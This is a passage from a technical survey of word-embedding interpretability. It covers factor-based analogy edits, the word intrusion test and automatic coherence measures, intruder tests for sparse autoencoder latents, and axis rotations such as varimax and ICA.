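Most of these results are expected, but the one for "unwise" is harder to explain. The word already has a negative prefix, so adding more of that factor should lead to other words with negative prefixes. "Prudent" may have been close to "unwise" from the start. The subtractions may also remove more of a factor than the word contains. If "soldier" had only 3 units of the "military" factor, subtracting 4 would leave −1, which a non-negative code cannot represent.

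The nearest word also depends on whether the search excludes the original word. If the "female" factor is at right angles to the vector for "king", and "king" has the average length, the edited vector still has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with "king". If the search includes "king", "queen" would have to be closer than that to be the nearest word. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether their search excludes the original word.

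Searches of this kind usually leave out the input words, as Mikolov and colleagues did when they introduced analogy questions. Linzen's *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016) allowed every word as an answer, and the nearest word was the third word in the question in 93 per cent of cases, so "debugging" minus "debug" plus "scream" would usually give "scream". *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) made the same change, and accuracy on the standard analogy test fell from 74 to 21 per cent.

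Zhang and colleagues show only eight edits. They report no success rate over a larger set of words and factors, and no comparison with adding a random direction of the same length. Nissim and colleagues give an example of how selected results can mislead. In the first version of a paper on bias in word vectors, the researchers accidentally ran their queries the wrong way round, but still found examples that seemed to support their hypothesis by picking suitable ones from the top answers.

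The edits also have no effect on any later computation, because GloVe is only a table of vectors. The only way to read an edited vector in this experiment is to list the words nearest to it. The results suggest that the factors correspond to real differences between words, such as the one between "king" and "queen", but they do not show whether a text classifier or other program that uses the vectors would treat the edited "king" as "queen". In a transformer, the later layers would use an edited hidden state to compute the model's output.

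### Solving analogies with factor groups

Zhang and colleagues also measured the factors' success rate on a full set of analogy questions. The test, by Mikolov and colleagues, has 14 types of questions, with 8,869 questions about meaning, such as capital cities and currencies, and 10,675 about grammar, such as plurals and past tenses. An answer counts as correct only if it is exactly the expected word.

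Plain vector arithmetic often finds a word with nearly the right meaning but the wrong form. For "worse" minus "bad" plus "cheap", the nearest word was "cheapest" instead of "cheaper". Zhang and colleagues therefore chose the nearest word that also met a condition based on the factor groups. For questions about male and female words, the answer had to have a higher activation on the "female" group than the male words in that part of the test.

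| Vectors | Plain arithmetic | With factor groups |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 72.69 | 77.96 |
| Skip-gram | 72.70 | 76.63 |
| CBOW | 72.56 | 75.59 |
| fastText | 74.42 | 75.86 |

The table gives the percentage of correct answers over all the questions. Accuracy rose in 50 of the 56 combinations of vectors and question type, stayed the same in three and fell in three. Zhang and colleagues think the falls occurred because the clustering did not put the right factors together. They number the question types without naming them, but if the numbers follow the order of the original test, two of the falls were for plural nouns and the largest gains were for verb forms, such as GloVe's rise from 64 to 84 per cent on past tenses.

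Plain arithmetic uses only the three words in the question, but the new method also uses a factor group for that type of question and a threshold taken from other words in the test. These gains therefore do not show that the factors make the vectors better at analogies in general. Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they chose the group for each type. If they chose it by looking at the questions or the scores, some of the gain comes from that choice. The results still support the factor names, because the dictionary learning used no information about question types and a group with the wrong meaning would have ruled out correct answers.

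A fairer comparison would give both methods the question type. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016) had already used the question type without factors in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*. One of their methods averages the vector difference between the two words over many example pairs of that type, leaving out the pair in the question, and adds the average to the third word's vector. Their main comparison gives each of the 14 question types equal weight. Averaging the scores of Zhang and colleagues the same way gives the following figures.

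| Vectors | Method | Plain arithmetic | With question type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | Factor groups (Zhang and colleagues) | 67.3 | 72.0 |
| Skip-gram | Average difference (Drozd and colleagues) | 66.6 | 78.3 |
| GloVe | Factor groups (Zhang and colleagues) | 70.0 | 75.6 |
| GloVe | Average difference (Drozd and colleagues) | 67.8 | 74.2 |

The average difference improved skip-gram's score much more than the factor groups did, and GloVe's by about as much. The comparison is rough because the two teams trained their vectors on different text. When every question has equal weight, which makes the many questions about capital cities count for more, the average difference helped skip-gram (75.1 to 80.3) but not GloVe (79.6 to 79.1). With this weighting, Drozd and colleagues' GloVe vectors did better with plain arithmetic than Zhang and colleagues' did with factor groups.

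Zhang and colleagues also used the factors to write three new types of analogy question. The "profession" factor suggested pairs such as "entertain" and "entertainer", and others suggested pairs such as "liberalism" and "liberal" or "marginal" and "marginalize". On these questions, the factor groups raised GloVe's accuracy from 59.6 to 67.2 per cent and skip-gram's from 40.5 to 44.4 per cent. This is weaker evidence than the results on the original test, because the factors had helped to define the new questions.

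## Measuring interpretability with the word intrusion test

Zhang and colleagues decided for themselves which of their factors had a clear meaning. Several groups that built sparse word vectors used the word intrusion test instead, which gives human judges a task with a right answer. The judge sees the words that rank highest on one dimension, mixed with one word that ranks low on it, and tries to pick out the odd one. This should be easy if the top words share a meaning, but otherwise the judge has to guess.

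### From topics to word vectors

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) introduced the test for topic models in *Reading Tea Leaves*. They added an intruder to the five most probable words of a topic and asked judges to find it. The intruder had a low probability in that topic, so it was unlikely to fit, and a high probability in some other topic, so judges could not reject it just for being rare. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people choose "apple", but in "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire" they can only guess. A topic's score, called model precision, is the share of judges who find the intruder.

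Eight workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk answered each item. The test covered three kinds of topic model, trained on newspaper and Wikipedia articles. The kind that generally best predicted the words of unseen documents had the least coherent topics.

Scores can also fall below chance. The top words of one topic were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, so at most one found the real intruder, even though the other four topic words clearly belong together.

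Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012), in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*, applied the test to word vectors. A dimension takes the place of the topic, and a word's value on it takes the place of the probability. Faruqui and colleagues followed their example and built each item as follows:

1. Choose a dimension and rank the vocabulary by its values on that dimension.
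2. Take the top four words.
3. Add an intruder from the bottom half of the ranking that is also in the top 10 per cent on some other dimension.
4. Shuffle the five words and ask a judge to find the intruder.

One of their items is "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity". The first four are the top words on one dimension of their sparse vectors. The intruder, "identity", is a top word on another dimension, together with "relationships", "connections" and "relations". The first four don't form an obvious category, since two concern the sea and two concern industry. A judge could still find the intruder, because "identity" is the only word that cannot be an adjective. A correct answer therefore does not prove that the judge saw a common meaning.

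Someone who guesses is right 20 per cent of the time with five words and about 17 per cent of the time with six. Subtracting the chance level from a score and dividing by the gap between chance and 100 per cent puts the two versions on the same scale. A score of 60 per cent then becomes 50 per cent with five words and 52 per cent with six.

### Scores for dense and sparse vectors

Faruqui and colleagues tested the 25 dimensions with the highest variance in each of their four sets of vectors, which gave 100 items for the dense vectors and 100 for the sparse ones. Three judges answered all of them. They found the intruder in 61, 53 and 56 per cent of the dense items (57 on average) and in 71, 70 and 72 per cent of the sparse items (71 on average). With this many items, the 14-point difference has a standard error of roughly 5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

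Agreement between the judges rose from 70 to 77 per cent, and Fleiss' κ, which corrects agreement for chance, rose from 0.40 to 0.45. (The paper's text describes the rise from 57 to 71 per cent as a rise in agreement, but its table lists these figures as accuracy.) The κ values fit a definition of agreement in which two judges both get an item right or both get it wrong. Two independent judges who are each right 71 per cent of the time would agree in this sense on 59 per cent of items. The observed 77 per cent is 44 per cent of the way from there to perfect agreement, close to the reported κ of 0.45. The judges therefore agreed only moderately on which dimensions were readable, and one person's answer about one dimension is weak evidence.

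Subramanian and colleagues ran a larger test for SPINE, their autoencoder. They drew 300 dimensions at random from each of six sets of vectors, and three Mechanical Turk workers answered each item, giving 5,400 answers. They used the majority answer for each item, or one of the three at random if all the workers disagreed. The table gives percentages of items.

| Source vectors | Measure | Original | Faruqui and colleagues | SPINE |
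|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | Intruder found | 22.97 | 28.18 | 68.35 |
| GloVe | At least two workers agree | 76 | 74 | 83 |
| GloVe | All three agree | 22 | 21 | 47 |
| word2vec | Intruder found | 26.08 | 41.75 | 74.83 |
| word2vec | At least two workers agree | 77 | 79 | 91 |
| word2vec | All three agree | 18 | 28 | 48 |

The original vectors score barely above chance, but the workers were not guessing. With the original GloVe vectors, all three workers agreed on 22 per cent of the items. If they had been guessing, all three would have agreed on only 4 per cent. They probably often chose a top word that looked more out of place than the intruder, as happened with "taxis".

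The method of Faruqui and colleagues scored 71 per cent in their own test but 28 and 42 per cent in the test by Subramanian and colleagues. Scores for the dense vectors also fell, from 57 per cent to 23 and 26, so the design of the test must account for much of the gap. One likely reason is that Faruqui and colleagues tested the dimensions with the highest variance, while Subramanian and colleagues chose dimensions at random. Subramanian and colleagues also used different judges, and sparse vectors with 1,000 dimensions instead of up to 3,000. Majority voting tends to raise the score when people do better than chance, so it does not explain the drop. For example, three independent workers who are each right 60 per cent of the time, with their errors spread evenly, would together score 72 per cent.

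Scores from different studies are hard to compare, but SPINE's lead within this test is large, at 40 points for GloVe and 33 for word2vec. Some of that lead may come from tuning, since Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings to produce coherent top words, which is close to what the intrusion test measures.

### Automatic substitutes

*When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026), which compares human and automatic evaluation of topic models, lists the cost of human annotation among the main obstacles to the test. Judges also need to know the words. Chang and colleagues removed proper nouns because early versions of their test required too much encyclopaedic knowledge, and Samadi and colleagues had trouble finding people who knew enough medicine to judge biomedical vectors.

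The most common substitute is a coherence score, which measures how often a dimension's top words occur together in a large body of text. Normalised PMI divides the PMI of two words by −log p, where p is the probability that they occur together, so it runs from −1 to 1. For example, if two words each occur in 1 per cent of text windows and occur together in 0.5 per cent, their PMI is log 50, or 3.9, and their normalised PMI is 0.74. The dimension's coherence is the average of this value over all pairs of its top words.

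Lau, Newman and Baldwin used normalised PMI in 2014 to estimate the ratings people give to topics. They also automated the intrusion test by training a ranking model on several measures of word association to pick out the intruder, as *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017) describes. Their automatic scores correlated with human results on newspaper and Wikipedia text, and Subramanian and colleagues used their coherence score to tune SPINE. But *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) reports that one topic model sometimes scored better than another on automatic measures when human judges did not find it better.

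Sun and colleagues used a distance ratio for word vectors. For each dimension i, they compare the distance from the intruder b_i to the k top words with the distances among the top words themselves:

Inter_i = (1/k) Σ dist(w, b_i), summed over the top words w

Intra_i = (1/(k(k − 1))) Σ dist(w, w′), summed over all ordered pairs of different top words

Distance ratio = (1/d) Σ Inter_i / Intra_i, summed over the d dimensions

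A ratio of 1 means that, on average, the intruder is as far from the top words as they are from each other. If the top words are 4 apart on average and the intruder is 6 from each of them, the ratio is 1.5.

The ratio is less sensitive than people are to a single stray word. If one of five top words is 6 away from the other four and from the intruder, the average distance among the top words rises to 4.8, and the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.25. A human judge would see two equally odd words and pick the real intruder only about half the time. The ratio is also somewhat circular. Because its distances come from word vectors, it measures whether a dimension agrees with the geometry of those vectors, which is useful evidence about meaning only if that geometry matches human judgement.

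Samadi and colleagues instead compared dimensions with 93 categories from a medical dictionary, which had an average of 62 words each. For a category of n words, they counted how many of its words were among the top γn words on a dimension, where γ is a whole number that sets how strict the score is. If 15 words of a 60-word category are in the top 60, the score with γ = 1 is 25 per cent. They did the same for the bottom of the ranking and kept the higher score. Each dimension gets the score of its best category, and the final result is the average over dimensions. This method needs no judges, but it gives a low score to a dimension with a clear meaning that matches none of the categories.

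Chatbots can also run a version of the test. *Contextualized Topic Coherence Metrics* (2023) gives a chatbot a topic's top words and asks it to name the topic in one word and list any words that do not fit. If the chatbot rejects 2 of 10 words, the topic scores 0.8. This version has no planted intruder, so there is no right answer to check against, and a chatbot that never rejected a word would give every topic a perfect score.

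### What the scores leave out

The test evaluates each dimension only by its strongest words. A SPINE unit can be fully active for 2,250 of the 15,000 training words without a penalty, but a judge sees only four of them. Since SPINE's values cannot exceed 1, many words may tie for first place, in which case the four shown are an arbitrary selection. A unit could get a perfect score even if it had no clear meaning beyond its strongest words.

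The choice of intruder also affects how hard the test is. In the version for word vectors, the intruder must rank in the top 10 per cent on some other dimension, but this excludes almost no words. If a word's ranks on different dimensions were unrelated, it would meet the condition on at least one of 49 other dimensions more than 99 per cent of the time. The intruder is therefore close to a random word from the bottom half of the dimension being tested, and a loose connection among the other four words is enough to reveal it. An intruder from a related subject is much harder to spot. Chang and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the poor scores of one of their models, which allows topics to be correlated.

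Narrow dimensions have an advantage on this test. A dimension whose top words are "1975", "1976", "1968" and "1970" would get a near-perfect score, whereas one for a broad property such as formality could have top words with little else in common. However, Chang and colleagues found that people did worse with models that had more, narrower topics. They also found that scores were somewhat lower for topics whose top words have many senses in WordNet (a correlation of −0.235). Discourse atoms were meant to explain such ambiguous words.

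The test scores each dimension separately, so it cannot detect repetition between them. A dictionary with 1,000 near-copies of one clear atom would score close to 100 per cent. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* adds a human test, topic word mixing, to measure how distinct the topics are.

Word intrusion scores also don't measure how a model uses a dimension. A text classifier could ignore a dimension that every judge understands, or depend on one that no judge can interpret. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, distinguish human-grounded evaluation, which checks whether explanations are useful to people, from functionally-grounded evaluation, which checks whether they accurately reflect the model. Word intrusion is a human-grounded test.

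### Intruder tests on sparse autoencoders

Researchers face the same measurement problem with sparse autoencoders trained on language models. An autoencoder's hidden units, called latents, respond to tokens in context, so judges must read passages instead of word lists. Most evaluations do not use intruders. In the usual procedure, described in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), a language model writes an explanation of a latent from texts that activate it, and the explanation is scored on how well it predicts the latent's activity. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, measures interpretability this way.

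Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, made the procedure cheap enough to use on a large scale. They estimate that writing explanations for a million latents would cost 200 dollars. In two of their scoring methods, a language model reads the explanation and then judges texts. In detection, it decides whether a whole text activates the latent, and in fuzzing, it decides whether the highlighted tokens in a text are the ones that activate it. They found that explanations based only on the strongest examples were often concise and specific but failed to cover weaker ones. A test with four top words has the same weakness.

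A low score under this procedure can mean that the latent is hard to understand or that the explanation is bad. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, therefore returned to the intrusion test. Each item has four short texts that activate a latent, with the activating tokens highlighted, and one intruder that does not activate it, with random tokens highlighted. To cover weak activations, they divided each latent's activations into ten equal groups by strength and took all four activating texts from one randomly chosen group.

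In one study, researchers tested 56 latents from four layers of SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million parameters, and took the human part of the test themselves. They found the intruder 65 per cent of the time overall and 78 per cent of the time for the strongest activations, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. A third of the latents scored over 80 per cent, and one in seven scored under 30. Because a person answered only 10 to 20 items per latent on average, the standard error for a single latent is typically more than 10 percentage points.

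Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores on the same test had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, about as high as the 0.87 correlation between two human judges in a smaller check with 40 latents. Its scores were usually somewhat lower than the humans'. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, found the intruder only 27 per cent of the time, so the choice of judge matters. Human intrusion scores had a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.50 with detection scores, which suggests that the tests based on explanations measure something partly different.

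Accuracy was up to 20 per cent lower for weak activations than for strong ones, but still well above chance. For the most interpretable latents, it stayed above 75 per cent even for weak activations. Paulo and Belrose also ran a version in which all five texts activate the latent, but one at a different strength. If a latent were either on or off, with a single meaning, a judge could only guess. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak example among four very strong ones 51 per cent of the time, so the texts changed with the strength of the activation. For a strong example among weak ones, accuracy fell to about 13 per cent, below chance. This may be because weak examples vary more, so one of them often looks like the odd one out.

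The test has since spread beyond text. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies it to Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure, using four real examples and one intruder per item. Of 141 latents, 61 scored significantly above chance (p < 0.05), compared with about 7 expected from guessing alone. The study uses a stricter threshold, counting a latent as interpretable only if judges find the intruder at least half the time. The choice of latents again affected the result. Almost none of the most frequently active ones had a clear meaning, so the researchers sampled from a lower range of frequencies.

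Testing the full range of activations addresses one weakness of the original test, but a high score still doesn't show what a latent does in the model. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues describe a latent in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple pattern. Intruder detection would probably give it a low score, because the test uses only those texts. Paulo and Belrose mention an earlier attempt, with mostly negative results, to replace latents' real activations with values that a language model had predicted from explanations.

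## Rotating the axes of word vectors instead of adding more

Most of the methods so far replace a word's few hundred numbers with a longer list that is mostly zeros. Other researchers kept the original number of dimensions and only rotated the axes. Rotation can make the axes easier to interpret without changing the distance between any two words, but a 300-dimensional space still has only 300 axes.

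### Why the axes are arbitrary

Let the rows of a matrix W be skip-gram's centre vectors and the rows of C its neighbour vectors, so that WCᵀ contains every dot product between the two kinds. Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, points out that the training objective of such models usually depends only on this product. For any invertible matrix S, replacing W with WS and C with C(S⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the product unchanged and so gives an equally good solution. The objective therefore does not align axes with meanings, and the final position of the axes depends partly on the random starting values.

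People usually keep W, ignore C and compare words by cosine similarity. Apart from a change of overall scale, S leaves all the cosines unchanged only if it is orthogonal, meaning it rotates the vectors, reflects them, or both. When S is orthogonal, (S⁻¹)ᵀ equals S, so the centre and neighbour vectors are transformed in the same way.

For example, suppose "italy" has the vector (1, 1) and "chairman" has (1, −1). Both words have the same value on the first axis. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (0, 1.41) and (1.41, 0), so each word now has an axis to itself. Both vectors still have length 1.41 and are still at right angles. Nearest neighbours and answers to analogy questions also stay the same, because they depend only on lengths and dot products.

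The same freedom makes it risky to assign meanings to the coordinates of an ordinary word vector. Zobnin shows that if two training runs produce nearly the same cosines, their vectors differ by roughly a rotation. A meaning found on the 31st coordinate in one run may therefore be spread over many coordinates in the next.

### Rotation by singular value decomposition

Zobnin used the singular value decomposition to look for axes that would come out the same every time. Once every word vector is scaled to length 1, the first axis lies along the direction in which the squared coordinates have the largest sum. Each later axis lies along the direction with the largest sum among those at right angles to all the earlier axes.

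To test whether these axes were stable, Zobnin trained two 100-dimensional fastText models on Russian Wikipedia and compared the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring words on each axis. The first axes of the two rotated models shared many more words than the original axes did, in almost the same order. The later axes matched less well because their sums of squares were nearly equal, and the decomposition does not determine unique directions for axes with equal sums. In several published Russian models, the first axes picked out groups such as surnames, foreign words, fairy-tale characters and words from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

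Zobnin also proposed a score for how interpretable axis k is:

Σ W_ik W_jk (W_i·W_j), summed over all pairs of words i and j

The score is high when similar words have similar values on the axis. Zobnin proved that the total over all axes is the same for every rotation, so on this measure a rotation can improve some axes only by making others worse. This result reflects the choice of score more than the readability of the axes, because the score depends only on WᵀW, which measures how much the vectors spread in each direction. For "italy" and "chairman", the score is 4 on both axes before and after the rotation, although only the rotated axes separate the two words. A criterion needs higher powers of the coordinates to distinguish the rotated axes from the original ones.

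### Varimax and the test by Park and colleagues

Psychologists have used such criteria for decades to interpret questionnaires. Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, give an example with six questions, three about solving engineering problems and three about interest in engineering. Before rotation, all six have values between 0.63 and 0.80 on the first factor. After rotation, the questions about solving problems have values above 0.8 on the first factor and below 0.2 on the second, while the questions about interest have low values on the first and at least 0.79 on the second.

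The most popular criterion is varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958. With n words, and y_ij as the value of word i on axis j after rotation, it looks for the rotation that maximises

Σ_j [ (1/n) Σ_i y_ij⁴ − ( (1/n) Σ_i y_ij² )² ]

The expression in square brackets is the variance of the squared values on one axis. It is large when a few words have large values on the axis and the rest have values close to zero. In the example with "italy" and "chairman", every squared value is 1 before the rotation, so the variance on each axis is 0. After the rotation, the squared values on each axis are 2 and 0, so the variance on each axis is 1 and the total over both axes is 2.

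Varimax belongs to a family of criteria that Charles Crawford and George Ferguson described in 1970. The rotation minimises

(1 − κ) Σ_i Σ_{j≠l} y_ij² y_il² + κ Σ_j Σ_{i≠l} y_ij² y_lj²

The first term penalises words that have large values on several axes, and the second penalises axes that have large values for several words. The number κ sets the balance between the two terms. With p words and m axes, κ = 0 gives the quartimax criterion, κ = 1/p gives varimax, κ = (m − 1)/(p + m − 2) gives parsimax, and κ = 1 gives factor parsimony.

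Park and colleagues trained 300-dimensional skip-gram and GloVe vectors on 1.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 306,491 words. They tried all four criteria with both orthogonal rotation, which keeps the axes at right angles, and oblique rotation, which lets the angles change and so changes the cosines between words. They also applied Faruqui and colleagues' sparse coding with 3,000 atoms, so their study compares rotation with an overcomplete dictionary on the same vectors and tests.

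They measured interpretability with the distance ratio, the automatic version of the word intrusion test, computed with cosine distances. The table gives this ratio for both kinds of vector, and three other scores for skip-gram.

| Vectors | Dimensions | Ratio, skip-gram | Ratio, GloVe | Word similarity | Grammar analogies | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 300 | 1.258 | 1.095 | 0.374 | 0.652 | 0.741 |
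| Sparse coding | 3,000 | 1.089 | 1.050 | 0.390 | 0.594 | 0.751 |
| Sparse coding, non-negative | 3,000 | 1.081 | 1.074 | 0.384 | 0.480 | 0.761 |
| Varimax, orthogonal | 300 | 1.477 | 1.289 | 0.374 | 0.652 | 0.744 |
| Parsimax, orthogonal | 300 | 1.596 | 1.261 | 0.374 | 0.652 | 0.744 |
| Factor parsimony, orthogonal | 300 | 1.300 | 1.102 | 0.374 | 0.652 | 0.744 |
| Varimax, oblique | 300 | 1.398 | 1.222 | 0.422 | 0.624 | 0.755 |

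The orthogonal rotations leave the similarity and analogy scores unchanged, as the theory requires. Sparse coding lowers the grammar analogy score by 6 points, or by 17 with non-negative codes. It raises the score by a point or two on sentiment, one of four classification tasks. Every rotation criterion except factor parsimony clearly improves the ratio, and the oblique version of factor parsimony lowers it. Factor parsimony sets κ = 1, which makes the objective depend mostly on how evenly the vectors' total squared length is spread across the axes, and this has little to do with meaning.

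An orthogonal rotation does not change the distances between words, so the original and rotated vectors differ only in which words rank highest on each axis. The improvement from 1.258 to 1.596 is therefore good evidence that rotation groups related words together. The comparison with sparse coding is much weaker evidence, because the ratio ranks the sparse vectors below the original ones, whereas human judges in two other studies found Faruqui and colleagues' sparse vectors easier to interpret than dense ones.

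The geometry of sparse codes may explain this disagreement. Park and colleagues do not say whether they measured distances between the original vectors or between the codes. Two codes with few active coordinates in common are nearly at right angles, even if the words are related. If the distances came from the codes, most of them would be close to 1, and so would the ratio. Averaging over dimensions also ignores how many there are. A dictionary with 1,000 clear atoms and 2,000 unclear ones could have a lower average than 300 rotated axes and still describe more topics.

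Park and colleagues chose example axes at random. The top words on one of the original skip-gram axes were "mining", "footballer", "population", "laps" and "settled". The top words on one rotated axis included "twitter", "facebook", "youtube", "myspace" and "internet", and those on another included "paintings", "portraits", "painting", "drawings" and "painter".

Some rotated axes have a clear meaning at both ends. One has "depends", "rely" and "focuses" at the positive end and "on", "upon" and "onto" at the negative end, and another pairs "years" and "weeks" with "many" and "ago". In these cases, people use words from one end next to words from the other. Usually, though, only one end is clear. With parsimax rotation, the ratios for the two ends had a correlation of −0.73. When Park and colleagues kept only the end with the larger values on each axis, the average ratio rose from 1.596 to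 2.442.

### Independent component analysis

An old objection to choosing a rotation this way is that if every rotation fits the data equally well, the resulting coordinates may not correspond to anything real. T. W. Anderson and Herman Rubin proved in 1956 that all rotations do fit equally well when the underlying factors follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) answers the objection with a theorem that James Clerk Maxwell published in 1860, which shows that the Gaussian is the only distribution of independent variables that looks the same after every rotation. With any other distribution, the data contain information about the direction of the axes.

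Sparse factors are far from Gaussian. A standard measure of this is kurtosis, the average fourth power of a variable's deviation from its mean, divided by the square of the average squared deviation. It is 3 for a Gaussian. Rohe and Zeng prove that a variable which is zero more than five sixths of the time always has a kurtosis above 3. If a meaning is present at the same strength in 5 per cent of words and absent from the others, an axis that measures only this meaning has a kurtosis of about 18. If such meanings are independent, an axis halfway between two of them has a kurtosis of about 10.5, and one that mixes 300 of them equally has about 3.05. Searching for the least Gaussian axes is therefore a way to separate the meanings. Like sparse coding, this works because each word has only a few of them.

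Independent component analysis (ICA) is based on this search. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, applied it to word vectors in three steps:

1. They subtract the average vector from every word vector.
2. They rescale the vectors so that they spread equally in every direction and no two axes are correlated, a step called whitening.
3. They find the rotation that makes the values on each axis as far from Gaussian as possible.

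The first example uses 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors trained on 17 million tokens. One axis has "cars" and "ferrari" among its top words, and another has "dishes", "meat" and "noodles". The vector for "ferrari" has large values on the axes for cars and for Italian things, and the vector for "kurosawa" has large values on the axes for film and for Japanese things.

They compared ICA with three other sets of axes for the same whitened vectors. The distance ratio was 1.04 for the axes closest to the original ones, 1.13 for principal components, 1.26 for varimax and 1.57 for ICA. The comparison is fair because all four sets of axes are rotations of each other, which leaves the distances between words unchanged. These ratios can't be compared with Park and colleagues' figures, which come from other vectors and another measure of distance.

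ICA's lead over varimax is surprising, because on whitened vectors varimax maximises the total kurtosis of the axes. One likely reason for the lead is that fourth powers give words with extreme values a large influence. A value of 10 contributes 10,000 to the fourth-power sum, but only about 9.3 to the log cosh function that ICA used here.

Whitening, unlike rotation, changes the cosines between word vectors. With all 300 coordinates, the whitened vectors had the right answer among the ten nearest words for 54 per cent of analogy questions on average, compared with 62 per cent for the unwhitened ones. Yamagiwa and colleagues therefore also applied ICA's rotation to the unwhitened vectors, which preserves their cosines. When they kept each word's ten largest coordinates and set the others to zero, ICA scored 41 per cent, the best factor rotation 29 and the original axes 13. A few ICA coordinates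 hold much of a word's meaning, but keeping only ten gave about a third fewer correct answers than keeping all 300.

Yamagiwa and colleagues also ran ICA separately on the vectors of seven languages, including English, Arabic and Japanese, and matched the axes using pairs of translated words. Many axes, such as those for first names, plants and meals, had a close counterpart in every language. This would be hard to explain if the axes were accidents of one training run. But the match is too loose for translation. Using the matched axes, they found the correct translation of an English word 19 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for principal components and 85 per cent for a map trained on translated words. They describe ICA as comparable to the supervised methods, but it was comparable to only one of the two, and only after they had distorted each language's vectors with a random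 matrix.

*SCDTour* (2025) sorts ICA axes and merges neighbouring ones to study how word meanings change over time. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) applies ICA to models that turn whole texts into vectors, and reports that the quality of the explanations depends heavily on the model and the dataset. For some datasets, the top words did not form a clear category. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) ran ICA on the fixed vectors that three transformers, including GPT-2, use to represent input tokens, and found readable groups there as well.

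### Rotations that use labels

After applying SVD, varimax or ICA, a person still has to work out what each axis means. In 2016, Sascha Rothe, Hinrich Schütze and colleagues developed a rotation method that instead starts from a property chosen in advance. According to *Rotate King to get Queen* (2019), they first learned an orthogonal transformation and then removed all but the relevant dimensions.

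The rotation is learned from words labelled, for example, as positive or negative. It concentrates the differences between words with opposite labels in one or a few axes, and keeps the differences between words with the same label small along those axes. In 2019, Philipp Dufter and Schütze replaced the gradual search for such an axis with a direct formula. For every pair of labelled words, let d be the difference between the two vectors, written as a column. The formula adds up the matrices ddᵀ for pairs with opposite labels, subtracts those for pairs with the same label, and takes the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue as the axis.

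Suppose the positive words are "superb" (2, 1) and "lovely" (1, 2), and the negative ones are "awful" (−1, −2) and "dreadful" (−2, −1). For the four pairs with opposite labels, the outer products of the difference vectors sum to a matrix with 38 on the diagonal and 34 elsewhere. For the two pairs with the same label, they sum to a matrix with 2 on the diagonal and −2 elsewhere. Subtracting the second matrix from the first gives 36 in every entry, and the main eigenvector of the result points along (0.71, 0.71). On this axis, both positive words have the value 2.12 and both negative words −2.12. The second axis contains only the differences between words with the same label.

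The first coordinate then gives a sentiment score for every word in the vocabulary, including words without labels. The rotation preserves all the information in the vector, but keeping only that coordinate discards the information in the others. The method also finds only properties that someone has labeled, so it cannot reveal unexpected ones, such as the "bedding" factor that Zhang and colleagues found in "king".

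### Three features in a plane

A rotation cannot give every feature its own axis when a space contains more features than dimensions. A simple case is three features in a plane, represented by unit vectors 120 degrees apart. The table shows a word with only one feature, first as coordinates on axes rotated so that one lines up with feature A, then as coefficients in a dictionary with three atoms, one along each feature.

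| Feature | Value on two rotated axes | Code with three atoms |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5, 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | −0.5, −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |

Only two axes fit in the plane at right angles, so at least one of the three features must be spread over both. Here B and C have the same value on the first axis and opposite values on the second. Varimax doesn't help, because its score for these vectors is 0.25 at every rotation angle. The dictionary has a separate atom for each feature and reconstructs every vector exactly.

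The axes are still partly readable if one uses both ends. Words with A score highest on the first axis, and words with B and C are at opposite ends of the second. But two axes have only four ends, which would not be enough for a plane with five or more features, and 300 axes have only 600.

Because the dictionary's three vectors add up to zero, a word with equal amounts of all three features has the vector (0, 0) and cannot be told apart from a word with none. A word with one unit each of A and B has the vector (0.5, 0.87), which equals minus C. The ℓ1 penalty is 2 for using A and B but only 1 for using minus C, so the method finds the right answer only if the codes are required to be non-negative. The dictionary can therefore hold more features than dimensions only when few of them are present at once. Under the superposition hypothesis, which researchers later tested on toy data, neural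 networks store features this way.

### Are more axes necessary?

It is harder to establish whether word vectors contain more features than dimensions. The best evidence that they do is that Arora and colleagues found about 2,000 fairly stable atoms in 300 dimensions, too many for any rotation to give each its own axis.

Yamagiwa and colleagues' results suggest that a vocabulary may not need the extra axes that a dictionary adds. A narrow topic does not need its own axis if two broader ones can describe it together, as the axes for cars and Italian things do for "ferrari". With 300 axes, there are 44,850 possible pairs. Similarly, Arora and colleagues' atom for biochemistry is roughly a sum of two broader directions. The number of features therefore depends partly on how finely one wants to divide meanings. A rotation may be enough if "biochemistry" can be a combination of axes, but representing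 it as a single item requires a dictionary.

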